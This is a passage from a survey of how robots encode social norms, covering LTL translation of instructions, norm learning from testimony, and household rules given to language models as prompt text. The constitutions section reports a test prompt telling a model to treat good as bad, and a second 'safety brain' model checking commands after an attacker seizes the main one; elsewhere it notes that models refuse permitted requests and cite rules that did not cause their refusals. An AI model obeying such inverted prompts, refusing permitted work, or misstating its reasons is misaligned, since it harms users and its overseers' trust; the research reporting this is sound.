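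The test has only 102 items, five of the eight models are small, and newer versions of the two strongest have since appeared. It also varies power, social distance and setting together, so it can't show how often a model fails because it misjudges authority. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) raises the broader concern that evaluations of language models have largely overlooked how language connects with action. A model that picks the right intention from a list might still choose the wrong action for a robot in a kitchen.

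The models have most trouble with unconventional hints, which idiomatic rules don't cover at all, so these weaknesses are not a reason to return to rules for understanding speech in general. The case for rules is stronger when the meaning depends on rank. DIARC can store the fact that Jim is a supervisor, and the rule about medical kits uses that fact every time. A language model might infer Jim's rank from his uniform or tone and get it wrong. But a designer could put the stored fact into the model's prompt, so the record of roles may be worth keeping even if a model replaces the rules that use it.

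Rules are also easier to inspect. If a rule-based robot brings a kit to someone who only wanted directions, it can give its actual reason, that it assumed the speaker was a supervisor, just as DIARC can when it refuses. Kim and colleagues asked their models to explain which parts of the image supported each answer, but a model's explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

Robots in use need corrections from the people around them, which weakens the case that rules are easy to correct. In principle, a programmer can change one interval and leave everything else alone, whereas retraining a model may alter its other responses. But as of 2020, Wen and colleagues knew of a formula for updating the rules during use but of no system that applied it when a person corrected the robot. A person can correct a language model in plain words, and the model can use the correction as long as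 the text stays in its input.

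## From natural-language instructions to formal norms

If a robot translates a spoken instruction into a formal norm, a planner can obey it for months and a solver can compare it with other norms. But people state rules loosely. Someone might tell a delivery robot, "Don't enter the lab while someone is working unless you are called." Let e mean that the robot enters the lab, w that someone is working there, and c that someone is calling the robot. A plausible translation into linear temporal logic (LTL) is

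G((w ∧ ¬c) → ¬e)

which forbids the robot to enter at any step when someone is working and nobody is calling it. Researchers have built translators for such sentences from grammars, from rules that fill in a frame, and from language models.

### Meanings attached to words

Dzifcak, Scheutz and colleagues (2009), in *What to Do and How to Do It*, used a grammar that attaches a piece of logic to each word. The logic is often a function that needs an argument, and the parser applies functions to arguments as it joins words into phrases. When it has parsed the whole sentence, it also has the formula. With suitable dictionary entries, the lab instruction would build up like this:

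1. "Enter the lab" gives e.
2. "Don't" negates the action: ¬e.
3. "While someone is working" adds a condition: w → ¬e.
4. "Unless you are called" adds an exception: (w ∧ ¬c) → ¬e.
5. The sentence is a standing rule, so G goes in front of the whole formula.

The order matters. If the entry for "don't" meant "never", step 2 would give G ¬e and step 3 would give w → G ¬e. A robot following that formula would stay out forever if someone was working when it received the instruction, and otherwise would have no restriction.

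The 2009 system translated each instruction into a temporal logic formula that stated the goal and an expression in dynamic logic, a logic of actions and their effects, that described how to reach it. The robot could then check the new goal against its existing goals before acting. Dzifcak and colleagues demonstrated this with spoken instructions in an office. DIARC's dictionary, which pairs grammar with logic, works on the same principle.

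An engineer can trace a mistake in such a system to a particular dictionary entry, but the system covers a limited range of language. If a person says "Keep out, people are working, I'll shout if I need you", the parser will probably fail. For norms, this failure is fairly safe, because the robot can detect that parsing failed and ask for clarification.

### Frames filled from taught sentences

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) combines a general-purpose parser with hand-written rules that detect statements of norms. The rules fill a frame with four slots: behavior, context, evaluation and prevalence. "You should not steal" fills the evaluation slot for stealing, and "People sometimes steal" fills the prevalence slot, so the robot can learn what people demand separately from what they do.

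The evaluation comes from the wording:

| Wording | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| ought to, should, must, or a bare command | Obligatory |
| can, may | Optional |
| should not, must not, cannot, do not | Impermissible |

"You can eat here" counts as optional, and not just as permitted, because a cooperative speaker who thought eating obligatory would have said so.

The list has no entry for "need not" or "don't have to". The parser represents "you should not knock" as not(ought(knock)), which strictly means only that there is no duty to knock, so a special rule converts it to a prohibition. If the parser gave "you don't have to knock" the same structure, the rule would wrongly convert that to a prohibition too.

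The lab instruction is too complicated for these rules. The contexts they cover are places and, in the later version that Olson describes, times. They would drop "while someone is working" and "unless you are called", and the robot would learn never to enter the lab. That mistake is inconvenient but safe, whereas dropping the condition from "Enter the lab if the alarm sounds" would give the robot a duty to enter regardless of the alarm. The rules also drop names, so "Karli should not eat in the library" becomes a norm for everybody.

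The robot can add information from later sentences to an existing frame, which is useful because people rarely state a whole norm at once. But in one of Olson's examples, this produces the wrong norm. Karli tells the robot not to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, and later adds that she is okay with it if her son is asleep. The robot adds "her son is asleep" to the context of the original frame, whose evaluation is still "impermissible". The frame now forbids the spatula exactly when Karli allows it, although the accompanying text describes it as a permission. The robot should have created a second frame for the permission. Adding "you are called" to the context of the lab norm would reverse that norm in the same way.

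Olson and Forbus tested their rules on 100 sentences that stated norms and 135 that did not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The rules found all 100 and wrongly flagged four of the others. After learning the norms, the system correctly answered all 94 questions about them. In Olson's later test of 105 sentences, the system found 48 of the 50 norms and produced a correct frame for each of the 48. These results show that the rules work on the patterns they were written for, but the scores are high partly because the researchers wrote or simplified the sentences, most of which had one action and one place.

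### Combining what several people say

Different people may teach the robot different norms. In one of Olson and Forbus's examples, a bus driver says that you may eat on the bus, two friends say not to, a stranger says you should, and a sign says you can. The system treats each statement as evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory, with a mass of 0.9 on the stated evaluation and 0.1 left undecided. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses, discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. Here "optional" and "impermissible" each get a belief of about 0.48, and "obligatory" gets 0.04.

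The system accepts a norm only if the midpoint of its belief interval is at least 0.9, so it accepts none of these norms. The intervals are all less than 0.01 wide, which correctly indicates that the evidence is mixed rather than missing. But contradictions account for 99.8% of the combined mass, so the narrow intervals are based on only the remaining 0.2%.

Olson's later theory starts from axioms that any method of combining testimony should satisfy:

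- Agreement between speakers strengthens a conclusion.
- The order of the statements makes no difference.
- Neither does the way the robot groups them.
- Counting the same statement twice adds nothing.
- No speaker's testimony can completely cancel another's.

A sixth axiom requires that the robot never accept two incompatible evaluations, such as obligatory and impermissible. Dempster's rule by itself violates two of the first five axioms. It counts repeated evidence twice, and it lets a speaker whom the robot trusts completely override everyone else. Under the theory, the robot therefore tracks which statements it has already used and never trusts any speaker completely.

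The axiom about order is compatible with Olson's calculus for conflicting instructions, in which the later one wins, because the calculus applies to one speaker and the axiom applies to a group. If one person says "stay out" on Monday and "come in" on Tuesday, that person has probably changed their mind. When the two instructions come from different people, their order is no evidence of what the group thinks. A robot needs both methods, and must know who is speaking to choose between them.

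The argument against ordinary probability is that Bayesian reasoning needs a prior probability for each norm, but nobody can measure how often people privately hold a belief. A hearer can instead estimate how often people speak sincerely in a given situation by considering how often it would do so itself. Olson's theory uses this estimate as the mass of a statement. A robot without experience of its own has no basis for the estimate, a problem the theory leaves open.

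The other part concerns ambiguity. Suppose a technician tells the robot "You don't have to knock", with a reliability of 0.9. A nervous student whose boss is watching says "Knock!", with a reliability of 0.3. The technician's words fit two evaluations, optional and impermissible, so the robot puts the mass on the pair. The two statements contradict each other with a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and scaling up the remaining 0.73 gives:

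| Evaluation of knocking | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Optional or impermissible | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Obligatory | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Impermissible | 0 | 0.96 |

The robot concludes that it has no duty to knock and remains undecided whether knocking is forbidden. A single probability distribution would have to divide the 0.86 between the two possibilities, although the technician gave no grounds for dividing it.

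Probability could also work here. A Bayesian could start with equal odds and estimate how often people say "you don't have to" about things they consider optional and about things they consider forbidden. Those estimates would be guesses, but so are the reliabilities. The advantage of belief functions is that the guesswork stays visible in the width of the interval.

### Language models as translators

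Language models cope with far more varied wording. Lang2LTL, the system that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) present in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, separates the names in a command from its structure:

1. GPT-4 finds the phrases that refer to places, such as "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system matches each phrase to the most similar entry on the robot's map and replaces it with a letter, which gives "Go to A, but only after visiting B."
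3. A smaller trained model translates this sentence into ◇A ∧ (¬A U B).
4. The system puts the places back in.

The translation model receives letters in place of place names, so it can work in a new city without retraining. Liu and colleagues trained it on 49,655 sentences, which they produced from 1,156 original commands by swapping these letters. On commands about 21 cities it had not been trained on, the full system was right 82% of the time. A four-legged robot using the system indoors was given 52 commands and refused the 12 that were impossible to satisfy.

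Commands that required new kinds of formula were harder to translate than commands about new places. All the translation models Liu and colleagues tried did worse on formulas unlike those in training, and the fine-tuned language models' scores dropped the most. Without further training, Lang2LTL scored 78% on a dataset from an earlier project, compared with 96% for a model trained on that data. Lang2LTL scored 49% on another dataset.

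Newer models have raised the scores without removing the gap. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, compared translators on three tests. One has commands for a robot that visits places and moves objects, another has nested formulas whose structure doesn't occur in the training data, and the last has commands for a mine rover. These are the percentages of correct formulas:

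| Translator | Places and objects | Unseen structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best fine-tuned small language model | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

Schön and colleagues did not train the two large models on any of this data, so the models' lower scores in the middle column probably reflect the difficulty of nested formulas. Unfamiliar structures clearly lowered the accuracy of the team's own translator. Trained only on the original sentences, it scored 44% on unseen structures, and in one run 96% of its errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. Adding training sentences with more varied structures raised the score to 66%.

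Their translator is small enough to run on the robot, and it doesn't generate text. For simple commands, it outputs answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. For nested commands, it builds the formula from the top down, choosing one symbol for each open position. Every possible set of answers produces a well-formed formula. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) instead obtains correct syntax by constraining a language model's output with a grammar, and *LTLCodeGen* (2025) does so by having a language model write code that constructs the formula. *T3 Planner* (2025) translates into signal temporal logic, which can express deadlines and durations.

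A syntactically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning, so researchers also check the translations. Schön and colleagues used the solver Spot to test whether each output allows exactly the same sequences of events as a reference formula. They also filtered their training data by back-translation. Claude Opus 5.5 rephrased 7,780 sentences, and a separate call to the same model translated each new version into a formula. They kept the 7,488 whose formulas were equivalent to the originals. This catches careless paraphrases, but a model that consistently misinterprets "unless" could make the same mistake when rephrasing and when translating. The solver also needs a reference formula, which a robot doesn't have when it receives a new instruction.

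*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) aims to translate instructions correctly with at least a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. The guarantee holds on average over instructions like those in a sample, not for each sentence separately, and it may fail if people start giving the robot different kinds of instructions.

### Well-formed formulas that encode the wrong norm

These tests consist mostly of tasks, and norms raise different problems. In "Go to A, but only after visiting B", it makes no difference whether "until" requires its second part to happen, because the robot has to visit B to reach A anyway. It does matter for prohibitions. In an example from Schön and colleagues, a robot that has been at street 5 must stay out of a parking lot until it gets to house 4. They translate this with the strong "until", so the robot must eventually go to house 4. The same pattern applied to the lab would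 give G(w → (¬e U c)), which the robot violates if somebody works there and nobody ever calls it.

The position of "unless" causes further errors. Suppose people work in the lab every day and go home at night. The table compares three well-formed translations in three situations. W is the weak "until", which doesn't require its second part to happen.

| Formula | Someone calls on Monday, and the robot enters uninvited during work on Tuesday | Someone calls, and the robot arrives ten steps later | Nobody calls, and the robot enters after work |
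|---|---|---|---|
| G((w ∧ ¬c) → ¬e) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| (w → ¬e) W c | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| G(w → (¬e U c)) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| What the speaker probably meant | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

None of the three is right. The formula at the start of this section fails because a call lasts only a moment, and the ban is back before the robot reaches the door. In the second formula, one call cancels the norm forever. A correct version, if nobody is working at the start, is

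G((¬w ∧ X w) → X(¬e W (c ∨ ¬w)))

Each time someone starts working, the robot must stay out until somebody calls it or the work stops. A designer could instead keep the first formula and define c as "the robot has an unanswered call". The norm would then depend on the code that determines when a call counts as answered.

"You don't have to clean the lab" is a permission and restricts nothing, so it should lead the robot to delete or weaken an existing norm. A translator that always outputs a formula may instead produce a ban on cleaning. If Schön and colleagues' translator finds nothing it recognizes, it outputs a formula that is always true. That is harmless for "don't have to", but if the sentence was a prohibition, the robot stores a norm that forbids nothing and gets no sign of the error. The grammar-based parser would at least have reported a failure.

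The tests contain few sentences that would expose such errors. In the test about places and objects, eight patterns such as "visit" and "avoid" cover all but four of the 678 reference formulas. One of the four bans picking up a certain bottle at a certain house. Like most social norms, it prohibits an action only in a certain context.

Translation errors also arise because people often leave out deadlines. "Come when you are called" becomes G(c → ◇e), which a robot can satisfy by coming a week later. The mine rover partly addresses this by representing explicit deadlines with statements such as *deadline_60*, which becomes true after 60 seconds. The formula requires the rover to leave the blast zone before then. The rover has such statements for 30, 60 and 120 seconds, so the translator would have to guess which one "quickly" means.

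Finally, each letter in the formula needs grounding. The rover's designers defined a low battery as one below 30%, but nobody has defined "working", which might include a person who is reading, or one who has gone to lunch while an experiment runs. Names can also be matched to the wrong place. Lang2LTL always chooses the most similar place on its map, so if the map has no lab, the ban will apply to some other room. If two places match, it picks one at random.

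### What the speaker can confirm

A robot can guard against mistranslation by repeating the norm to the speaker before storing it. Schön and colleagues rule this out because they want a translator that works without asking for clarification, but Liu and colleagues recommend asking when two places match. Repetition is a good way to catch some errors. A speaker who said "You don't have to knock" will object to "I must never knock", and a speaker who hears "I will never enter the lab" will notice the missing conditions.

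Asking the speaker to confirm a paraphrase works poorly for "unless". A robot could describe all three formulas in the table as "I won't enter while someone is working unless I'm called", and the speaker would agree each time. Questions about particular cases would be more informative. When two candidate formulas are not equivalent, a solver can find a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids. The robot could turn that sequence into a question such as "If you call me today, may I come in tomorrow without being called?" The answer would eliminate at least one candidate. The robot would have to limit such questions to differences that matter, because few people will answer ten questions about when it may enter a room.

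Even good questions can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. If none of them includes a deadline, the solver will find no difference to ask about. The speaker also can't tell from the words "someone is working" that the robot's camera detects only people who are moving. To find that out, they would have to see the robot stop at the door while someone sits reading inside.

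## Household rules given to robots as plain text

If a language or vision-language model runs the robot, a designer can put a norm into the model's prompt as a sentence. This avoids errors in translating the norm into a formula. In the household test *LUDIUS*, for example, one rule bans the use of speakers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. but lets the television run muted with captions. At 11:10 p.m., a resident who wants to see the weather asks the robot to put the news on. The robot should turn on the picture and captions and leave the speaker off. Refusing counts as a failure because the rule allows the news to be shown this way.

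Nothing translates this sentence into another form, and the model determines when the norm applies, so the wording must convey everything that other encodings express through operators, weights or superiority relations. "Unless" can introduce an exception, and a phrase can set a priority, as when Isaac Asimov's second law requires robots to obey orders "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". If the wording doesn't settle a question, such as whether an alarm clock counts as a speaker, the model has to rely on its training.

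### A week of house rules

*LUDIUS*, by Kim and colleagues, gives every model the same system prompt, a text that comes before any conversation. The prompt instructs the model to behave like a considerate member of the household and states that people hear only what the model sends through a tool called *say*. It ends with facts about the particular house, including its rooms and the rules that hold all week.

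The prompt also tells the model that it has information beyond these rules. Another tool, *memory_fetch*, searches a store of facts from earlier in the week, such as preferences, promises and rules mentioned in conversation, and returns ten of them. The prompt tells the model to check this store first when a request involves somebody's belongings, plans or past events. A norm in the store can affect the robot only if the model searches for it.

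Selecting facts in this way seems to help. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67.0% of episodes in the three general household weeks when it read the full text of every earlier scene. With the memory tool it passed 77.4%, although its score fell slightly in one of those weeks.

*LUDIUS* has 750 scored episodes. In 100 of them, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, under customs that the prompt spells out. Kim and colleagues tested 13 models, and these are the results for eight of them:

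| Model | Seollal episodes passed | Seollal episodes with a suitable aim | All episodes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% | 91% | 82.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 92% | 77.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 88% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 85% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 82% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 72% | 79% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 56% | 24.3% |

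The middle column counts episodes in which the robot tried to do something socially appropriate, whether or not it succeeded. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of these models, often wrote a suitable reply but never called *say*, so nobody heard it.

One Seollal episode shows how a model can obey a rule and still go wrong. Emma has an exam in the afternoon and asks for something filling. Under a household rule, nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam, and Grandma has said that everyone may now share the food from the ceremony table, which includes rice cakes. Kim and colleagues describe eight runs, four of which failed. The robot advised against the soup in all eight. But Kimi K3 and a small model trained by Kim and colleagues missed Grandma's permission and told Emma that the ceremony food was still off limits. The other two failures did not involve prohibitions. GPT-5.6 Sol offered a rice meal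 and then found no cooked rice, and GPT-6 Astra agreed on rice cakes but never fetched them.

### Reversing the rules

A model could score well on the Seollal episodes by following the rules in the prompt, or by ignoring them and relying on prior knowledge of Korean customs. To distinguish the two, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules and the scoring in 11 episodes. For example, where the original rule has the robot serve elders before children, the reversed rule has it serve children first. A robot that relied on custom would pass the original version and fail the reversed one.

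Seven models and 11 episodes make 77 pairs. Kim and colleagues kept the 57 pairs in which the model had passed under the original rules:

| Model | Passed the original | Also passed the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |

In one pair, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an elder something with both hands when its prompt contained the original rule, and with only one hand after the rule was reversed. The only failure came from Gemini 4 Argon in an episode about serving rice-cake soup. The model used up its allowance of calls searching its memory, so the failure doesn't show that it preferred the usual custom.

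This is good evidence that the sentence in the prompt determined what the robot did in those episodes. Some of the models would probably have failed a second attempt by chance even under the same rules, which makes 56 out of 57 more impressive. However, the experiment leaves out the 20 pairs in which a model didn't pass the original, where it might have been ignoring the rule. The reversed customs were also harmless, and a model trained to avoid danger might comply less readily with a rule that seemed unsafe.

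### Failing to notice and failing to act

A robot can break a norm because it never recognized that the norm applied, or because it recognized this and still chose the wrong actions. *NormAct* helps to separate the two. In each of its 550 simulated scenes, the robot can reach an ordinary goal with or without violating a norm. In one type of scene, the robot must get to a trash bin across a road that has a crosswalk. The prompt states the goal alone, with a general reminder to follow traffic rules, or with an explicit instruction to use the crosswalk.

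Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) planned actions for every scene. Another model then sorted the failures by cause. All figures are percentages of all trials:

| Text in the prompt | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal | Failed to recognize the norm | Sacrificed the goal or the norm for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 24.7 | 20.3 | 47.3 | 6.8 |
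| General reminder | 43.9 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| Specific rule | 63.8 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 21.9 |

Stating the norm removed most failures to recognize it, but about half of the trials still failed. In roughly three quarters of those, the classifier attributed the failure to something other than not recognizing the norm. These failures were mistakes about the scene, such as misjudging where something was, or cases where the planner had the norm but chose the wrong action, target or order.

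The classifier's labels are only approximate. They matched a human reviewer's in 97 of 120 cases, and the reviewer could see each label while checking it. Oddly, planners also "failed to recognize" a norm in 12.5% of trials when the prompt stated it. Some of these planners may have ignored the stated norm, which is a different fault from failing to infer one.

Individual tasks show the problem without relying on the labels. In one, the robot is lost and has to ask for directions while two people are talking and another person stands alone. Telling it not to interrupt conversations raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which it both complied and asked someone for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. The instruction specified what to avoid, and in half of the trials the robot complied without completing the task. In the queue task, the specific rule forbids cutting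 in line, but the robot passes only if it goes to the end of the queue or waits there. It succeeded in only 32.0% of trials.

*NormAct* also compared several kinds of text with Gemini 3 Pro as the planner:

| Text added to the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000 | 24.5% |
| A description of the relevant part of the scene | 67.1% |
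| The specific rule | 70.4% |

A large library of norms was therefore almost useless here, while a one-sentence description, such as one saying that a tap is running, worked nearly as well as the rule. *NormAct* attributes this to the difficulty of finding the relevant evidence in an image. That is probably part of the explanation, but nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene. Some descriptions also contain hints about the norm, such as the one for a private bedroom, which includes an instruction to consider whether to go in.

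These scores are lower than those in *LUDIUS*, but the two tests use different models, scenes and actions, so the difference doesn't show that one kind of rule is harder to follow.

### Written constitutions

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has tested much longer rule texts. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the word "constitution" for a set of written rules at the start of a prompt. They generated most of their constitutions automatically. A model is given a photograph of an ordinary home or office and suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw. An image generator makes the new picture, and the model writes rules to prevent accidents in that scene. Software then merges the rules, leaving out those that repeat or conflict with earlier ones.

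In a further process, a model adds exceptions by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and amending the rule to cover it. For instance, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the model amends the law to require minimizing harm.

To test a constitution, Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether various instructions violated it, and compared the answers with people's judgments of which instructions were undesirable. They then repeated the test with a prompt telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution strictly. These are some of the results:

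| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two general principles after one amendment | 388 | 88.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 generated rules after two amendments | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

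The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the last row. In the ordinary test, that constitution of nearly 300,000 characters scored only about four points higher than no constitution and slightly lower than two amended sentences. The wording of the question may explain part of the four-point gain, since without a constitution the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable.

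The swapped test is more informative about text as a representation, because it shows how much of the norm is in the words. "Do no harm" depends on how the model interprets harm, while a rule against leaving a fenced area means the same whatever the model treats as good. Long, specific constitutions performed much better in this test, but they are slow to process and hard for people to review. Amendments didn't always help, as the row for Asimov's laws shows.

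These results measure how well the model judges actions, not how a robot behaves. In a live demonstration over video, the model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, citing a rule about living things. It also rejected cutting a banana because another rule protected fragile items. That rule was sensible, but the model wrongly treated the banana as fragile.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of grounding directly. Their rules concern a robot's physical limits, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and the model must point to suitable objects in a picture. Even with such clear rules, models available in September 2025 pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The worst errors involved the shape and type of the robot's gripper. Giving models more time to reason reduced violations,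 and models that the researchers trained to reason about such limits did best.

Google DeepMind's later models have improved further. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks, as the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints. A new test also measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls to the tools that move the robot. Yet its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids its use in safety-critical work, including healthcare, so a hospital could not use it for the tasks of the robots R1 and R2.

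### Easy to edit, hard to verify

Plain text can state any norm that people can put into words, including ones with vague terms like "disturb" that a designer would struggle to define for a solver. A family can change a rule by retyping it, and the reversal experiment suggests that a good model will follow the new version at once. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every generated constitution, because a rule that robots must stop when humans are near may suit a factory but would be unacceptable in a hospital.

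However, the effects of editing a prompt are less predictable than they seem. Kim and colleagues used software to rewrite the general instructions in the system prompt. For a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the new prompt repeated the instruction about using *say*, and the number of episodes in which the robot never spoke fell from 463 to 218. When they optimized the prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, that number rose from 87 to 148. A designer can compute the consequences of changing one defeasible rule, but must run the robot again to find out what changing a prompt does.

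A rule given as text also doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow it. A planner with a hard constraint can't return a plan that breaks it, but a model can read a rule correctly and still break it. Writing the rule in logic doesn't add a guarantee if the formula only goes into the prompt, because the model still has to interpret it and no solver enforces it. In *SENTINEL* (2025), safety rules written in either English or temporal logic made the plans of nearly all models safer than no rules did, but a model that misread a rule could still produce an unsafe plan.

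Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a second model that checks each command against the constitution before the robot acts, much as DIARC checks actions against its list. They tested this in seven driving situations, assuming that an attacker had already taken over the main model. The second model caught every bad command with some constitutions, but it also did so with careful prompting and no constitution, so the test is better evidence for a second check than for the written rules. They state that their constitutions are not for uses that need safety guarantees.

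The loss of inspectability is harder to judge than the other losses, because anyone can read plain-text rules, while not everyone can read a costmap. However, a solver cannot check English sentences for conflicts, as the SLEEC tools do with their own rules, unless someone first translates the sentences into logic, which introduces errors. When a model refuses a request, its output can cite a rule, as in the banana example, but that rule may not be what caused the refusal.

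Rule reversal is a partial remedy. If a designer reverses or deletes one sentence and the robot's behavior changes to match, that sentence caused the change, even if the model explains its behavior differently. The method is similar to switching off one layer of a costmap, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. But it is slow because each result covers only one rule in one scene. Testing 30 rules one at a time in 100 scenes would take 3,000 runs, and testing every pair of rules together would take another 43,500.

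## What the encodings share, where they differ and what they cost to compute

Santos, Zahn and colleagues found in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* that researchers who work on software agents don't agree on what a norm should contain. Every format in their survey has a deontic operator, a behavior and someone to whom the norm applies, but only some add a context, activation conditions or sanctions. The robot encodings differ even more, as the table shows.

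| Encoding | Form of a norm | Activation | Exceptions | Conflict | What the robot can explain | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic logic (hospital) | Formula with an "ought" operator | Overseers assert a code | None | Everything becomes obligatory | The proof | One worked example |
| Norm network (library) | Context, operator and action, with a belief interval | Context conditions are true | Another norm with more conditions | No rule for choosing | The norm and its evidence | Surveys, simulated learning |
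| DIARC | Forbidden actions and states, rules about duty | Check before each action | Permissions and exceptions in rules | The robot refuses | The rule that blocked the action | Robot demonstrations |
| Weighted temporal logic | Formula and weight | None, all norms always count | Inside the formula | Lowest total penalty | Which norms each plan breaks | Four simulated scenarios |
| SLEEC rules | "When … then …" with a deadline | Trigger event | "Unless" inside the rule | Software searches for it before use | The rule and exception that applied | Nine sets of rules |
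| Defeasible rules | Rule that others can defeat | Conditions follow from the facts | A separate, stronger rule | Stronger rule wins, or neither holds | The derivation | Pac-Man, simulated robot arm |
| Navigation costs | Numbers on a floor grid | Detected people, layers switched on | Lower cost or layer off | Cheapest path | At most, which layer caused a detour | Hallway studies |
| Dialogue rules | Utterance and context imply an intention | Match with speaker and words | Separate rules for other contexts | The robot asks | What it assumed about the speaker | Demonstrations, surveys |
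| Translated instructions | Formula or frame made from a sentence | Depends on the target format | "Unless", if translated correctly | Depends on the target format | The sentence and its translation | Sets of sentences, one walking robot |
| Plain text | Sentence in a prompt | The model decides | In words | The model decides | A rule it cites, perhaps not the cause | Simulated homes |

Every encoding in the table relies on perception for its facts, so none can make up for a person the camera missed. Storing exceptions separately from the norm makes them easier to add, but harder to read together with the norm than if they were written into it.

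Conflicts are hard to find in any large collection of norms. All the detection methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed compare norms two at a time, so they can miss conflicts that involve three. For example, a robot that must stay with a patient, must fetch a nurse and must not use the phone can obey any two of these norms but not all three. A hundred norms form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so checking every triple takes about 33 times as many comparisons as checking every pair.

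### Four meanings of "strength"

Suppose a nurse tells a delivery robot to stay at least 50 centimeters from a trolley of sterile instruments. Four different quantities could count as the strength of this norm:

| Quantity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Does the norm exist? | Belief interval [0.7, 1] |
| Importance | How much does a violation matter? | 100 per centimeter |
| Rank | Which rule wins if two contradict each other? | Above "take the shortest route" |
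| Degree of compliance | How well does this act comply? | 5 centimeters too close |

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, keep importance and degree apart. Each norm has a weight α and a function φ, which is positive or zero when the robot complies and negative when it doesn't. The cost of an action is

Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

Suppose the robot also has a norm to stay 120 centimeters from people, with a weight of 5 per centimeter. It can choose between two routes. Route A passes 45 centimeters from the trolley and exactly 120 from a visitor. Route B passes 60 centimeters from each. The costs are 100 × 5 = 500 for A and 5 × 60 = 300 for B, so the robot should take B. If it treats the degree of violation as the norm's importance, it compares 5 centimeters with 60, takes A and risks contaminating the instruments.

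Batzorig and colleagues also define a "conscience score", the sum of all αᵢφᵢ, which lets good behavior under one norm make up for bad behavior under another. Route B scores 100 × 10 − 5 × 60 = +700, even though the robot is much too close to a visitor. The cost Ψ avoids this because it counts only violations. In both formulas, the weights also convert between units. If another norm limits noise in decibels, its weight must convert decibels to the same scale as centimeters, so the weights alone don't show which norm matters more.

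Evidence for the norm also affects the choice of route. With the interval [0.7, 1], the expected cost of route A lies between 350 and 500, always above 300. If the interval were [0.3, 1], the expected cost would lie between 150 and 500. The better route would then depend on whether the norm exists, so the robot should ask.

Ranks don't add up as weights do. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* illustrates this with a platypus. One rule classifies it as a mammal because it is a monotreme, and another because it has fur. Two rules oppose this, one because it lays eggs and the other because it has a bill. The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule, and the fur rule outranks the bill rule. Neither supporting rule outranks both opposing rules, but the platypus is still classified as a mammal because each opposing rule is outranked by one of them. Ten more opposing rules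 would not change the conclusion if each were outranked by a supporting rule.

Some systems rank norms by weight. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). With a cyclist present, the car correctly stays where it is but still incurs a penalty of 1 for failing to make way. In a second version, the duty to move right applies only if the car can rule out a cyclist. The car behaves the same way and incurs no penalty. The second version is better for a designer who wants to judge the car by its violation record.

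### What reasoning costs in the worst case

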